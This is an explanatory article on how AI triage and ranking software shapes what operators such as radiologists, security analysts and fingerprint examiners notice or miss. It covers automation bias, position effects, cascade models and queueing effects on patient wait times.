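# How AI Decision-Support Systems Rank and Display Information, and What Operators Then See or Miss

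## From the system's output to what the operator notices

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and presents findings, rankings or recommendations to an operator, the person who decides or acts on them. Radiologists use such systems to read scans, nurses to watch for patients who are getting worse, security analysts to sort warnings from computer networks, and commanders to compare plans. In most of these jobs, more material arrives than anyone can study closely, so how the software sorts and displays it affects what the operator examines and what nobody sees.

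Take a hospital that receives 200 scans a day. Without software, the radiologists read them roughly in order of arrival. With it, a model computes a score for each scan, say for the likelihood of bleeding in the brain. The hospital and its supplier then have to settle how that score reaches the radiologist, and there are several things they can vary:

- the order of the reading list, with high-scoring scans at the top (a ranking)
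- a cut-off, the score or list position below which scans do not appear at all
- marks, meaning boxes, circles or colours that point to a place within the image
- scores and labels, such as a percentage, a colour code or a flag on the whole scan
- timing, since the output can appear before, during or after the radiologist's own reading
- a written summary of the scan and the patient's history, which has room for some facts and leaves out others

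Two hospitals could run the same model and miss different patients if they present its output differently. Regulators sometimes restrict how output is presented. The US rule on radiological triage software, which FindLaw reprints, covers products that notify clinicians about urgent scans. Such a product can change which scan a radiologist opens first, but it does not mark a location in the image and "does not remove cases from a reading queue". The standard of care remains the default for every case, according to the Federal Register (2020).

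### Three ways to lose a critical item

A critical item is one that the operator needed to act on, however small or unlikely it looked. A miss is a critical item that the operator did not report or act on.

Some critical items never reach the operator because their score fell below the cut-off or the summary left them out. A commander who receives three courses of action, for example, cannot choose a fourth that the planning software discarded. If a hospital's software doesn't show an item to radiologists, training them will not help them catch it. The hospital has to change the cut-off or the model, and it will discover the loss only if somebody reads a sample of what the software left out.

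Other items appear on the screen, but nobody looks at them. A scan may still be at position 180 in the queue when the shift ends, or a radiologist may open it but never look near the nodule. The remedy is to raise the examination probability, the chance that an operator looks at an item given where and how it appears, by changing the display or the workload. Logs of which scans people opened, or eye tracking within the image, can show whether an item was missed this way.

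Operators also miss some items that they look at but dismiss. A hospital might reduce these misses with better images, a second reader, or a change in how much evidence the radiologist wants before calling something suspicious. It can measure how often they happen by mixing seeded cases, which have known answers, in with the real ones, if it also has some record of where the readers looked.

Eye-tracking research has long separated the last two kinds of loss. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe a study by Kundel, Nodine and Carmody of clinicians who searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the misses, the clinician's eyes never settled on the nodule, which the researchers called a search error. In the other 70% or so, the clinician looked at the nodule but did not report it. These were either recognition errors (25% of all misses),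 in which the eyes stopped there briefly and moved on, or decision errors (45%), in which they stayed or came back. The usual dividing line between a brief and a long look is 600 milliseconds within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*.

Those proportions come from chest films and do not carry over well to other kinds of imaging. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* cites a study of lung screening with CT, which images the chest in slices, where decision errors made up a fairly small share. In a virtual fly-through of the colon, there were almost no search errors. The 600-millisecond cutoff is also crude. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single cutoff may misclassify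 some misses. Misses can be sorted more reliably by whether the reader looked at the abnormality than by which of the two kinds of failure followed.

### Attention and search

People can see a whole image at once but can't recognise everything in it, so they have to search. Wu and Wolfe use the term "useful field of view" for the area around the point of gaze in which a person can do the task. For faint lung nodules, Kundel and colleagues put its most effective radius at 3.5 degrees of visual angle, a little less than the width of two thumbs at arm's length. When Carmody and colleagues flashed chest films for 300 milliseconds, about the length of one fixation, detection dropped by half for nodules 5 degrees from the point of gaze. The size of the field varies with the target and its surroundings, so any claim that a radiologist "covered" some percentage of an image depends on an assumed field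 size.

A few simple features, such as colour and orientation, are exempt from this limit. The visual system processes them across the whole image in parallel, and they can guide attention, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. A red box on a grey scan therefore draws the eye with no effort from the reader. The box is meant to do this, but it can also hold attention so firmly that the reader neglects the rest of the image, which is known as attentional tunnelling.

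Operators are poor at reporting where they have looked. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds, long enough for about twelve fixations, and then clicked on twelve places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. A radiologist's own account is therefore weak evidence of whether she checked the left lung.

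Experts look at less of an image than beginners do because they have learned where disease turns up, so partial search is not in itself a fault. In one study, radiologists searched an average of 26% of the lung tissue, and that 26% contained 75% of the nodules. Radiologists already searched selectively before they had decision-support software, and the software changes which areas they search.

### Rare targets

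Critical items are scarce in most of the settings where people use these systems. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. In a standard laboratory search, half the trials contain a target. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared on 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared on 10%, and 30% when they appeared on 1%.

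One early explanation was that people get used to pressing the "absent" key and press it by mistake. Such slips account for some of the errors, but the effect remains when experimenters remove them. Kunar describes Wolfe and Van Wert's explanation, in which people stop searching sooner when targets are rare and also need more evidence before they report one. Eye tracking supports the first part, showing that people make fewer eye movements at low prevalence and more often fail to look at the target. Rarity therefore contributes to two of the losses described above, items that nobody looks at and items that somebody looks at and dismisses.

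Training does not seem to stop people from missing rare targets. When Evans and colleagues slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into a clinic's reading procedure, trained readers missed the cancer 30% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* says the effect is stubborn and also affects airport screeners and drivers. The effect also seems to apply to each kind of target separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

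### Sensitivity and criterion

A high miss rate can mean that an operator cannot tell critical items from harmless ones, or that she can but wants a lot of evidence before she speaks up. Signal detection theory separates the two. A hit is a critical item that the operator reports, and a false alarm is a harmless item that she treats as critical. Let H be the share of critical items that she reports and F the share of harmless items that she wrongly reports. The miss rate is then 1 − H. Two measures follow:

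d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, increases as the operator gets better at telling the two kinds of item apart. The criterion, c, is zero when she is not biased towards either answer and positive when she is biased towards answering "nothing there".

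Suppose the hospital's radiologists report 90% of critical scans (H = 0.90) and wrongly report 10% of harmless ones (F = 0.10). Then d′ = 1.28 + 1.28, about 2.6, and c = 0. Now suppose they become more cautious about reporting scans, and H falls to 0.70 while F falls to 0.02. Since z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.02) is −2.05, d′ is still about 2.6, but c has risen to about 0.8. The radiologists can tell critical scans from harmless ones as well as before, but they now miss 30% of the critical scans instead of 10%.

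If two of each day's 200 scans are critical, 100 days bring 200 critical scans and 19,800 harmless ones. Over that time, the lenient radiologists miss 20 patients and raise 1,980 false alarms, while the strict ones miss 60 and raise 396. Anyone who spends the day dealing with false alarms will be tempted to adopt the strict policy. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much harm a miss does.

In a small test, a reader may find every seeded case, which makes H equal to 1 and z(H) infinite. The common fix is to replace a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases. For a reader who finds all of 20 seeded cases, this gives 0.975.

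Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see whether the criterion or sensitivity changes when targets become rare. The criterion shifted strongly towards "absent", by 1.80 standard deviations. Sensitivity did not change reliably (0.13, with a confidence interval that includes zero). The true criterion shift is probably smaller than 1.80, since smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign of publication bias. The shift was larger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because they learned how rare targets were from a long run of confirmed "absent" answers. Radiologists seldom get such immediate feedback, so, as Caruso and colleagues note, laboratory studies that provide it may overstate the effect for many real settings.

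Both measures use only the operator's answers, so they cannot show whether she looked at an item she missed. They also do not cover items that a cut-off removed before she started.

### Following the system, and relaxing without a flag

Once software recommends an answer, the operator can rely on it instead of searching and judging for herself, and so repeat its errors. This is automation bias. Complacency is a related problem in which the operator checks the software less than its error rate warrants. In the standard review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice,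 and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the software did not prompt them. Training and instructions did not prevent it, and it affected teams as well as individuals. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the two phenomena overlap and that attention is central to both.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The product was a simulation and was wrong unusually often, so these numbers do not predict what happens in a clinic. The same readiness to follow advice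 helps when the advice is good. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, cites a study of 223 physicians and nurses in which correct AI recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold.

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance from reliance, which is more useful for display design than discussing trust in general. Compliance means acting when the system raises a flag. *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* describes reliance as the tendency to "refrain from actions as long as no alert is issued", though many recent papers on AI use the word loosely for following advice of any kind. Different system failures affect compliance and reliance. According to Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision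 Neuroscience*, operators who see many false alarms comply less or spend time verifying each alarm, while operators who see the system fail to raise alarms go back to monitoring for themselves.

A radiologist recognizes a false alarm as soon as she opens the flagged scan, but she notices a critical finding in an unflagged scan only if she reads it carefully. Reliance on the system makes her read unflagged scans less carefully, which endangers those patients. Excessive compliance with flags, by contrast, wastes time and leads to unnecessary follow-up.

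If the software flags 95% of the critical scans among the hospital's 20,000 and 10% of the harmless ones, it flags 2,170 scans, of which 190, or about 9%, are critical. The 17,830 unflagged scans include 10 critical ones, roughly one in 1,800, so a radiologist reading them would meet a critical scan about every ten working days. The radiologist can reasonably relax, because more than 99.9% of these scans are harmless, but they include every critical scan the software missed. Critical scans are also rarer here than the targets in the baggage game, which players found only 27% of the time. That percentage should not be applied to radiologists, but good software does make the remaining scans harder to search than the original 200 a day.

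There is some direct evidence that a missing prompt does harm. In earlier experiments that Kunar describes, volunteers learned to look for rare cancers in mammograms with the help of computer marks. Correct marks improved detection, but volunteers missed cancers much more often when the software left a cancer unmarked or marked the wrong place.

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, use the term "AI Omission Trust" for the clinical version, in which clinicians treat the absence of an alert as positive evidence that the patient is safe. They have not tested this proposal, and it is very close to what Meyer already called reliance. They do make a useful point about how records can hide the software's role. When a radiologist follows a wrong flag, the log contains it, but when she relaxes because there was no flag, the incident report shows only an ordinary human oversight. The usual protection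 against automation bias is to make clinicians commit to their own judgement before they see the output. Karraz and Shahin argue that this cannot help, because without an alert there is no moment at which to ask for that judgement. That holds if the hospital asks only about flagged scans. It could instead ask for an independent reading of all 200 before it reveals any output, though this would take up much of the time that the software was supposed to save.

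## Position in a ranked list

Operators usually start at the top of a ranking and often stop before the end, so a good ranking gets the important items read. For the same reason, an operator is more likely to find the same critical item at rank 2 than at rank 15.

A simple model splits the chance of finding an item into two factors:

P(found at rank k) = e(k) × d

Here e(k) is the probability that the operator examines the item at rank k, which is zero below the cut-off, and d is the probability that she recognises a critical item as critical once she examines it. She can miss a critical item because she never looks at it, which is more likely when e(k) is low, or because she looks at it and dismisses it, which is more likely when d is low.

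The cascade model describes how e(k) falls. The reader starts at the top, examines one item at a time and may stop after each. If the chance of stopping is always s, she reaches rank k only by deciding to carry on k − 1 times, so e(k) = (1 − s)^(k − 1). With a 10% chance of stopping and d = 0.8, the model gives these figures:

| Rank | Chance that she examines the item | Chance that she finds it |
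|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 72% |
| 5 | 66% | 52% |
| 10 | 39% | 31% |
| 15 | 23% | 18% |
| 20 | 14% | 11% |

Better training can do little to help operators catch a critical item at rank 15. Even an operator who recognised every critical item she examined would miss this one 77% of the time, because she would not have examined it.

It is a simplification to assume that readers have a constant chance of stopping at each item. *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell and Taylor, 2008) applies a different model to web search, in which people leave as soon as they see a worthwhile document. The chance of reaching an item then depends on what is listed above it. If the first two results each have a 50% chance of satisfying the reader, only 25% of readers reach the third. If each has a 5% chance, about 90% do. This model suits an operator looking for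 one thing, such as the owner of a fingerprint, who may stop at a convincing candidate. A radiologist with a queue of scans has to keep reading after she finds a bleed. She stops when her shift ends or somebody interrupts her, which is closer to a constant chance of stopping.

### Separating position from quality

If the scores are reasonably accurate, the items at the top are better than those below, so people would choose them more often even if position had no effect. A log of choices therefore reflects both the quality of the items and any effect of position. On a platform for short-term work, for example, the chance that a user marked a recommendation as a favourite fell by about 10 percentage points between rank 1 and rank 16, according to *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026). The platform had not randomised the order within the list, so some of that fall may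 reflect worse recommendations at lower ranks.

Swapping items separates the two. Suppose half the operators see a seeded case at rank 2 and the other half see it at rank 15. If the first group finds it 72% of the time and the second 18%, then

[e(2) × d] ÷ [e(15) × d] = e(2) ÷ e(15) = 0.72 ÷ 0.18 = 4

The item is the same in both groups, so d cancels, and operators are four times as likely to examine rank 2 as rank 15. The swap gives only this ratio. Examination probabilities of 90% and 22.5% would produce the same results if d were 0.8 as 80% and 20% would if d were 0.9. Finding the actual probabilities requires recording what operators opened or looked at, or assuming that everyone examines the first item.

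Moving a critical scan from rank 2 to rank 15 in live use to measure the effect of position would endanger a patient. Swapping neighbouring items is much safer, and the results can be chained, since e(1) ÷ e(3) equals e(1) ÷ e(2) multiplied by e(2) ÷ e(3). Errors also multiply along the chain, so comparing distant ranks takes a lot of data. Randomising only part of the data can also be enough. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) compares workers' ratings of AI-written answers collected in random order with ratings collected in a fixed order, and adjusts the fixed-order ratings for the estimated effect of position.

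All this assumes that d stays the same as the item moves down, and an experiment by Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, shows how badly that assumption can fail. They gave 18 people search tasks, placed the best result at one of six ranks on a page of ten, and tracked their eyes. When people were looking for a piece of information, the reported percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

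| Rank of the best result | Looked at it (of 18) | Clicked on it (of 18) | Share of lookers who clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 16 | 94% |
| 2 | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| 4 | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

When the right result was first, 17 people looked at it and 16 clicked it. When it was fourth, 16 looked at it and 3 clicked it. Almost all of the drop in clicks came from people who saw the right result and passed over it. Below rank 4, people also stopped looking. A researcher who recorded only clicks in a swap experiment would wrongly conclude that people are about five times as likely to examine rank 1 as rank 4.

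Guan and Cutrell suspected that people trusted the search engine's order over their own impression of the results. People often looked at the right result for a while without clicking on it, and when it was at rank 4 or lower, they clicked on the top result 46% of the time. The effect was weaker when people were looking for a particular website, which is easier to recognise. With the target at rank 8, ten people looked at it and four clicked on it. The numbers in each condition are tiny, but the results show why a hospital needs to log which scans radiologists open as well as what they report.

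### Web searchers

The best-known evidence about position comes from Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), who tracked the eyes of 29 undergraduates as they searched Google for the answers to ten questions (*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*). The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. Attention dropped around rank 6 or 7, because only five or six results fitted on the screen without scrolling. Once students had scrolled, they gave the remaining results fairly equal attention. They read roughly, but not strictly, from top to bottom, as the cascade model assumes. Before clicking on the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first only 74%, though eye-tracker error explains some of that gap.

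In a second phase, the researchers secretly changed the order of results for some of a new group of 22 students. Some saw the top two results swapped, others saw the whole page in reverse, and the rest saw Google's own order. Separate judges rated which results looked more promising. In the swapped condition, when the judges preferred the second result, students still clicked the first but not the second ten times, and the second but not the first seven times. When the judges preferred the first result, those counts were 15 and 1. Quality affected what students clicked, but the top position was enough to offset a difference in quality that the judges could see.

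Students who saw the reversed page looked further down, and the average rank of their clicks rose from 2.66 to 4.03. The probability that someone examines a given rank therefore varies, because people search harder when the top of the list looks poor. The extra searching only partly compensated for the reversed order, since the students clicked less often and on less relevant results.

Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that students' choices were strongly biased towards higher links even when the descriptions were less relevant (*In Google we trust*, 2007). That paper should probably not count as a second experiment, because the Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007) describes 22 Cornell undergraduates, ten questions and the same two manipulations, which matches the second phase of the work by Joachims and colleagues. Only 16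 of those students produced usable eye-tracking data, five or six in each condition.

A replication in 2016 found that searchers relied less on position than in the original study. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, showed 25 students in Germany the same three kinds of page. Google's top result drew about 80% of first clicks in its normal place, 55% when it was second and 50% when it was last. Position affected where students looked more than relevance did, but relevance had a much larger effect on what they clicked. Most of these students were taking courses in library and information studies, so they may have been unusually careful. They also spent 38 seconds on a reversed page, compared with 17 on a normal one, and an operator with 200 scans to read may not have that extra time.

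Craswell and Taylor worked on a much larger scale, altering the ranking of a major search engine and observing how clicks changed. A simple decay of attention with rank fitted the data poorly, as did the idea that some people click on the first result regardless of what it is. The cascade model, in which people leave once they find something worthwhile, best fitted the clicks at early ranks. This is a reason to treat the constant 10% above as an illustration and to measure the real curve. People still show position bias. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that, in a song-choice task, people who chose independently showed a stronger position bias than AI agents did.

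### Experts and professionals

Web searchers want one good answer and lose little if they pass over a better one, but position also affects experts reading in their own field. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, emails economists a weekly list of new working papers, which has more than 23,000 subscribers. For years the order depended on when staff finished processing each paper, which had no detectable relation to quality. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, in *It's Good to Be First*, found that the first paper on the list received about 33% more views, 29% more downloads and 27% more citations.

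Subscribers with academic email addresses were only slightly less affected. For them, first place raised views by about 28%. The effect on views was larger in lists of more than 20 papers (39%) than in shorter ones (30%). After the first paper, views fell by only about 1% per place, and the last paper also got a boost. The cascade model predicts neither the sudden drop after first place nor the boost at the end. Feenberg and colleagues think it more likely that busy readers skim the list, glancing at a few prominent places. The NBER has randomised the order separately for each email since September 2015.

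Position affected these readers even though they had no reason to think that the first paper was better. Operators who use an AI ranking do have such a reason, so they may follow the order more closely. But operators are also supposed to find every critical item, a duty that economists choosing papers do not have.

Fingerprint examiners are much closer to that situation. They run a print from a crime scene through a database, and the software returns a ranked list of similar prints. The examiner then decides which, if any, came from the same finger. For *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011), Dror and Wertheim sent thousands of such lists to 23 qualified examiners as part of their normal casework, without telling them about the study. They used 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality and lists of 10 or 20 candidates. Most lists did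 not contain the true match, since most real searches find no match. In the rest, it came first, last or fairly close to either end. As in other swap experiments, different examiners saw the same print with its match in different places.

The true match's position in the list affected how often fingerprint examiners wrongly ruled it out or called it inconclusive, especially when they spent little time on the comparison. When they identified the wrong person's print as a match, they tended to pick it from the top of the list, even when the right one was further down. Changing the scores beside the candidates did not have these effects. The top of a list can therefore draw attention away from the items below it and also produce false alarms, which in forensic work may put an innocent person under suspicion.

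*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) found a weaker effect with a much shorter list. In the experiment, 149 members of the public compared a surveillance image with three candidate faces, none of which was thought to show the perpetrator. The faces appeared in random order, but the first always had the highest confidence score. People rated the first face as more similar to the perpetrator (4.2 out of 7, against 3.2 for the last) but were no more likely to choose it. Score and position always varied together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects on the ratings. Participants had to rate all three faces before choosing, which made the examination probability 1 at every rank. The result suggests that such a requirement could limit the harm from ranking.

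Outside fingerprint examination, it is hard to find comparable experiments with operators who read AI-ranked lists, such as clinicians, recruiters or security analysts, even among studies from 2025 and 2026. Rank probably affects what these operators miss, since it affects students, economists and fingerprint examiners. The size of the effect in a stroke unit or a security team is unknown, and ratios from web search cannot replace measurements made there.

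### Unlikely items with severe consequences

Even a perfectly accurate score can put items in the wrong order if it measures the wrong thing. Many systems sort items by how likely they are to be real problems. A warning with a 5% chance of being real and a loss of 1,000 if ignored would rank below one with a 90% chance and a loss of 10. Sorting by likelihood times loss would reverse the order, since the expected loss is 50 for the first warning and 9 for the second.

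The cascade model shows how much this can matter in a list of 15 warnings, where 14 are the likely, mild type and one is the unlikely, severe type. The example again assumes that the operator has a 10% chance of stopping after each item and an 80% chance of recognising a real problem, and that finding the problem prevents the loss.

| | Sorted by likelihood | Sorted by expected loss |
|---|---|---|
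| Rank of the severe warning | 15 | 1 |
| Chance of finding it, if it is real | 18% | 80% |
| Expected loss prevented, out of 176 | 65 | 90 |
| Real problems found, on average | 5.6 | 5.0 |

Sorting by expected loss prevents nearly 40% more harm, but the operator finds fewer real problems. A manager who counts confirmed problems per shift would conclude that the new order is worse.

Ranking by expected loss has other drawbacks. The warning at the top is a false alarm 19 times out of 20, and operators who see many false alarms comply less. If that made the operator take the whole list less seriously, the benefit would disappear once her chance of recognising a real problem fell from 80% to about 58%. The order also depends on small probabilities, which are the hardest to estimate because there are few past cases to learn from. If the true chance of the severe event were 0.5% instead of 5%,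 its expected loss would be 5, and it would belong at the bottom. Somebody also has to decide how much worse a missed bleed or a stolen database is than a minor problem. Sorting by likelihood involves the same judgement, because it treats all losses as equal, which people seldom believe they are.

The best order also depends on how long each item takes to check. If the severe warning takes an hour and each mild one takes five minutes, checking the mild ones first addresses more expected loss per minute (1.8 against 0.8). A team with only an hour should then start with the mild warnings, unless it can give the severe one to somebody else. In a queue of patients' scans, the order also determines how long each patient waits, and the wait can do harm even if someone eventually reads every scan.

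### Near-duplicates

Ranking systems usually score each item separately, regardless of whether the operator has just seen a nearly identical one. For example, one faulty server might set off 12 similar, high-scoring security warnings that leave an unusual login at rank 13. Under the same assumptions as before, the analyst would find the login 23% of the time. If the software grouped the 12 warnings into one entry, the login would move up to rank 2 and she would find it 72% of the time.

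The duplicates give her several chances to notice the faulty server. If each warning gave her an independent 80% chance, the full set would raise her overall chance from 80% to about 98%. The gain would be smaller for near-identical warnings, because whatever led her to dismiss the first would probably lead her to dismiss the second. Either way, the gain does not make up for the lower chance that she sees the login.

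Grouping works well when the items share a cause, but it hides items that have a different one. For example, an attacker's activity that resembles the server fault could be placed in the group, where nobody looks. Showing each group's size and least typical member would reduce this risk but make the screen busier.

A diversity rule is less drastic. The software fills the list one place at a time and lowers each candidate's score according to how closely it resembles items already chosen. Say a second server warning scores 0.90 and has a similarity of 0.95 to the first, while the login scores 0.60 and has a similarity of 0.10. If the penalty is half the similarity, the server warning drops to about 0.43 and the login to 0.55, so the login takes second place. The weight of the penalty is a matter of judgement, but if it is too high, the list fills with unusual items, and several patients with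 the same dangerous condition might lower one another's rank. A diversity rule therefore suits repeated reports of one event much better than separate patients with similar cases.

Removing a look-alike can also help an operator choose correctly among the items she examines. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) give the example of Alice, who has three possible routes and mistakes the second for the best 10% of the time. If her navigation software shows only the first and third, she always picks the best one. They also prove that, under some conditions, an algorithm that makes different mistakes from the person can help more than one that shares her preferences. These results are theoretical and concern choosing one item from a short list. The benefit also depends on the software keeping the best route, because Alice cannot choose a route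 it has removed.

### Reserved places, shuffling and list length

A designer can reserve a few high places for items chosen by another rule instead of changing the whole order. Rank 3, for example, might always go to the most severe possibility, however unlikely. Each reserved place pushes the items below it down by one, which in the cascade example reduces each item's chance of being examined by a tenth. Filling the place at random from the bottom of the list is fairer but catches very few critical items. In the hospital described earlier, about one unflagged scan in 1,800 was critical, so filling one place a day at random would turn up a critical scan about every 1,800 days. Random places are more useful for estimating examination probabilities than for protecting patients.

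Stewart and Kukucka report that some fingerprint examiners have proposed a more radical remedy: removing the scores and shuffling the candidates. If examiners compare every candidate, shuffling does little harm and stops the software's top-ranked candidate from always getting the advantage of first place. But if they tend to stop early, shuffling loses the benefit of the ranking. With a 10% chance of stopping after each of 20 candidates, an examiner would find a match in a random position only 35% of the time, compared with 80% if the software had correctly put it first.

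Shuffling therefore needs a list short enough for examiners to finish. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, say that examiners typically compare the top 10 to 20 candidates. A longer list protects against the software's ranking errors, since a list of 10 leaves out a match ranked 15th. But in the cascade example, doubling the list from 10 to 20 raises the average number of candidates examined only from 6.5 to 8.8. Requiring examiners to compare all 20 would take far more time, and Dror and Wertheim found the strongest position effects in hurried comparisons. Gibb and Riemen also say that when a search finds nothing, examiners often mark the print's features differently and search again, which can bring a match that ranked too low to make the first list to the top of a new one.

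Economic theory treats list length as a balance between coverage and the effort of searching. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models a shopping assistant that knows only part of what the customer wants. The less it knows, the more products it has to show to cover the possibilities. Two of the model's assumptions fit operators badly. The first is that the customer always identifies the best product on the list, so position has no effect. The second is that search effort grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from 10 products to 20 adds as much effort as going from 100 to 200. For a radiologist who has to open every scan, effort grows roughly in proportion to the number of scans. The useful length of her list is the number she can read properly in the time she has. If the software regularly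 puts critical scans below that point, the hospital needs a better ranking or more readers.

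## Order and reading effort in a work queue

In many radiology departments somebody has to report every scan, so the examination probability is 1 at every rank. The order can still change how long each patient waits and how carefully the radiologist reads each scan.

### From the scan to the reordered list

When a scan is complete, the images go to the hospital's archive and to the triage software. The software first checks whether it can assess that type of scan, such as a head CT. A model then computes a score for one condition, such as a bleed, and the software flags the scan if the score is above a threshold. It either moves the flagged scan to the front of the reading list or notifies the radiologist. All other scans, including those the software cannot assess, stay behind the flagged ones in order of arrival.

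*A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 of these products. Most detect a single condition, so a hospital may run several at once. It can then read all flagged scans in order of arrival, or rank the conditions and read, for example, every suspected blocked artery before any suspected bleed.

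### How long flagged and unflagged scans wait

Queueing theory gives the average wait in each group. Suppose scans arrive at random, averaging 10 an hour, and one radiologist takes an average of 5 minutes to read each scan. Suppose also that reading times are exponential, meaning most are short, a few are long, and the time already spent on a scan doesn't help predict how much longer it will take. The radiologist is then busy a fraction ρ = 10 × 5 ÷ 60 = 5/6 of the time.

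A new scan first has to wait for the one she is reading. She is busy with probability 5/6, and the scan in hand then needs another 5 minutes on average, so this part of the wait is

W₀ = 5/6 × 5 = 4.17 minutes

In order of arrival, the new scan also waits for those already in the queue. Their average number is the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait, W, a result known as Little's law. Each takes 5 minutes, so together they add ρW:

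W = W₀ + ρW, which gives W = W₀ ÷ (1 − ρ) = 25 minutes

Now let the software flag some of the scans. The radiologist always finishes the scan in hand and then takes the next flagged one, if there is one. Let ρ₁ be the share of her time that flagged scans take up and ρ₂ the share that the others take up. A flagged scan waits for the scan in hand and for flagged scans ahead of it:

W₁ = W₀ + ρ₁W₁, which gives W₁ = W₀ ÷ (1 − ρ₁)

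An unflagged scan waits for the scan in hand, for everything already in the queue, and for any flagged scans that arrive and overtake it in the meantime:

W₂ = W₀ + ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + ρ₁W₂, which gives W₂ = W₁ ÷ (1 − ρ)

| Share of scans flagged | Average wait if flagged | Average wait if not flagged | Average over all scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 10% | 4.5 minutes | 27 minutes | 25 minutes |
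| 50% | 7 minutes | 43 minutes | 25 minutes |

The last column never changes. As long as reading times stay the same, reordering only moves waiting time from some patients to others.

When the software fails to flag a critical scan, the patient's wait depends heavily on how many other scans it flags. If it flags 10%, the patient waits 27 minutes, 2 minutes longer than without the software and about 23 minutes longer than with a flag. If it flags 50%, the patient waits 43 minutes, 18 minutes longer than without the software. Delays of this size matter in stroke care. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which treating patients 15 minutes sooner left 3.9% of them less disabled.

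The same FDA analysis calculates the average wait for all patients who have the condition. If Se is the software's sensitivity, meaning the share of critical scans that it flags, the average is

Se × W₁ + (1 − Se) × W₂

The overall average wait stays at 25 minutes, so critical scans wait less on average than they would in order of arrival whenever the software flags a larger share of them than of all scans. Software can easily meet this condition. If it flags 10% of all scans and 90% of critical ones, the critical scans wait an average of 6.8 minutes.

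Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold until the software flags half of all scans and 99% of critical ones. The average wait for critical scans rises slightly, to 7.5 minutes. One critical scan in 100 goes unflagged instead of ten, but that patient waits 43 minutes instead of 27. The lower threshold may still be the right choice if harm grows steeply between 7 and 27 minutes, which average waits don't show.

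Radiologists could also stop reading a scan as soon as the AI flags another. In the 10% example, flagged scans would then wait about half a minute, and the others nearly 28 minutes. However, the formula assumes that a radiologist can put down a half-read scan and pick it up again without losing time or overlooking anything.

### Busy and quiet hours

A flag can save a patient only the time he would otherwise have spent waiting. If 6 scans an hour arrive instead of 10, scans read in order of arrival wait an average of 5 minutes, and flagging 10% of them saves each flagged patient less than 2.5 minutes. At 11 an hour, the average wait is 55 minutes, and a flag saves 50. Thompson and Levine's team found a similar pattern using a more detailed model with 10-minute readings. The average saving for diseased patients was about 2 minutes when a lone radiologist was busy 30% of the time and about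 36 minutes at 80%.

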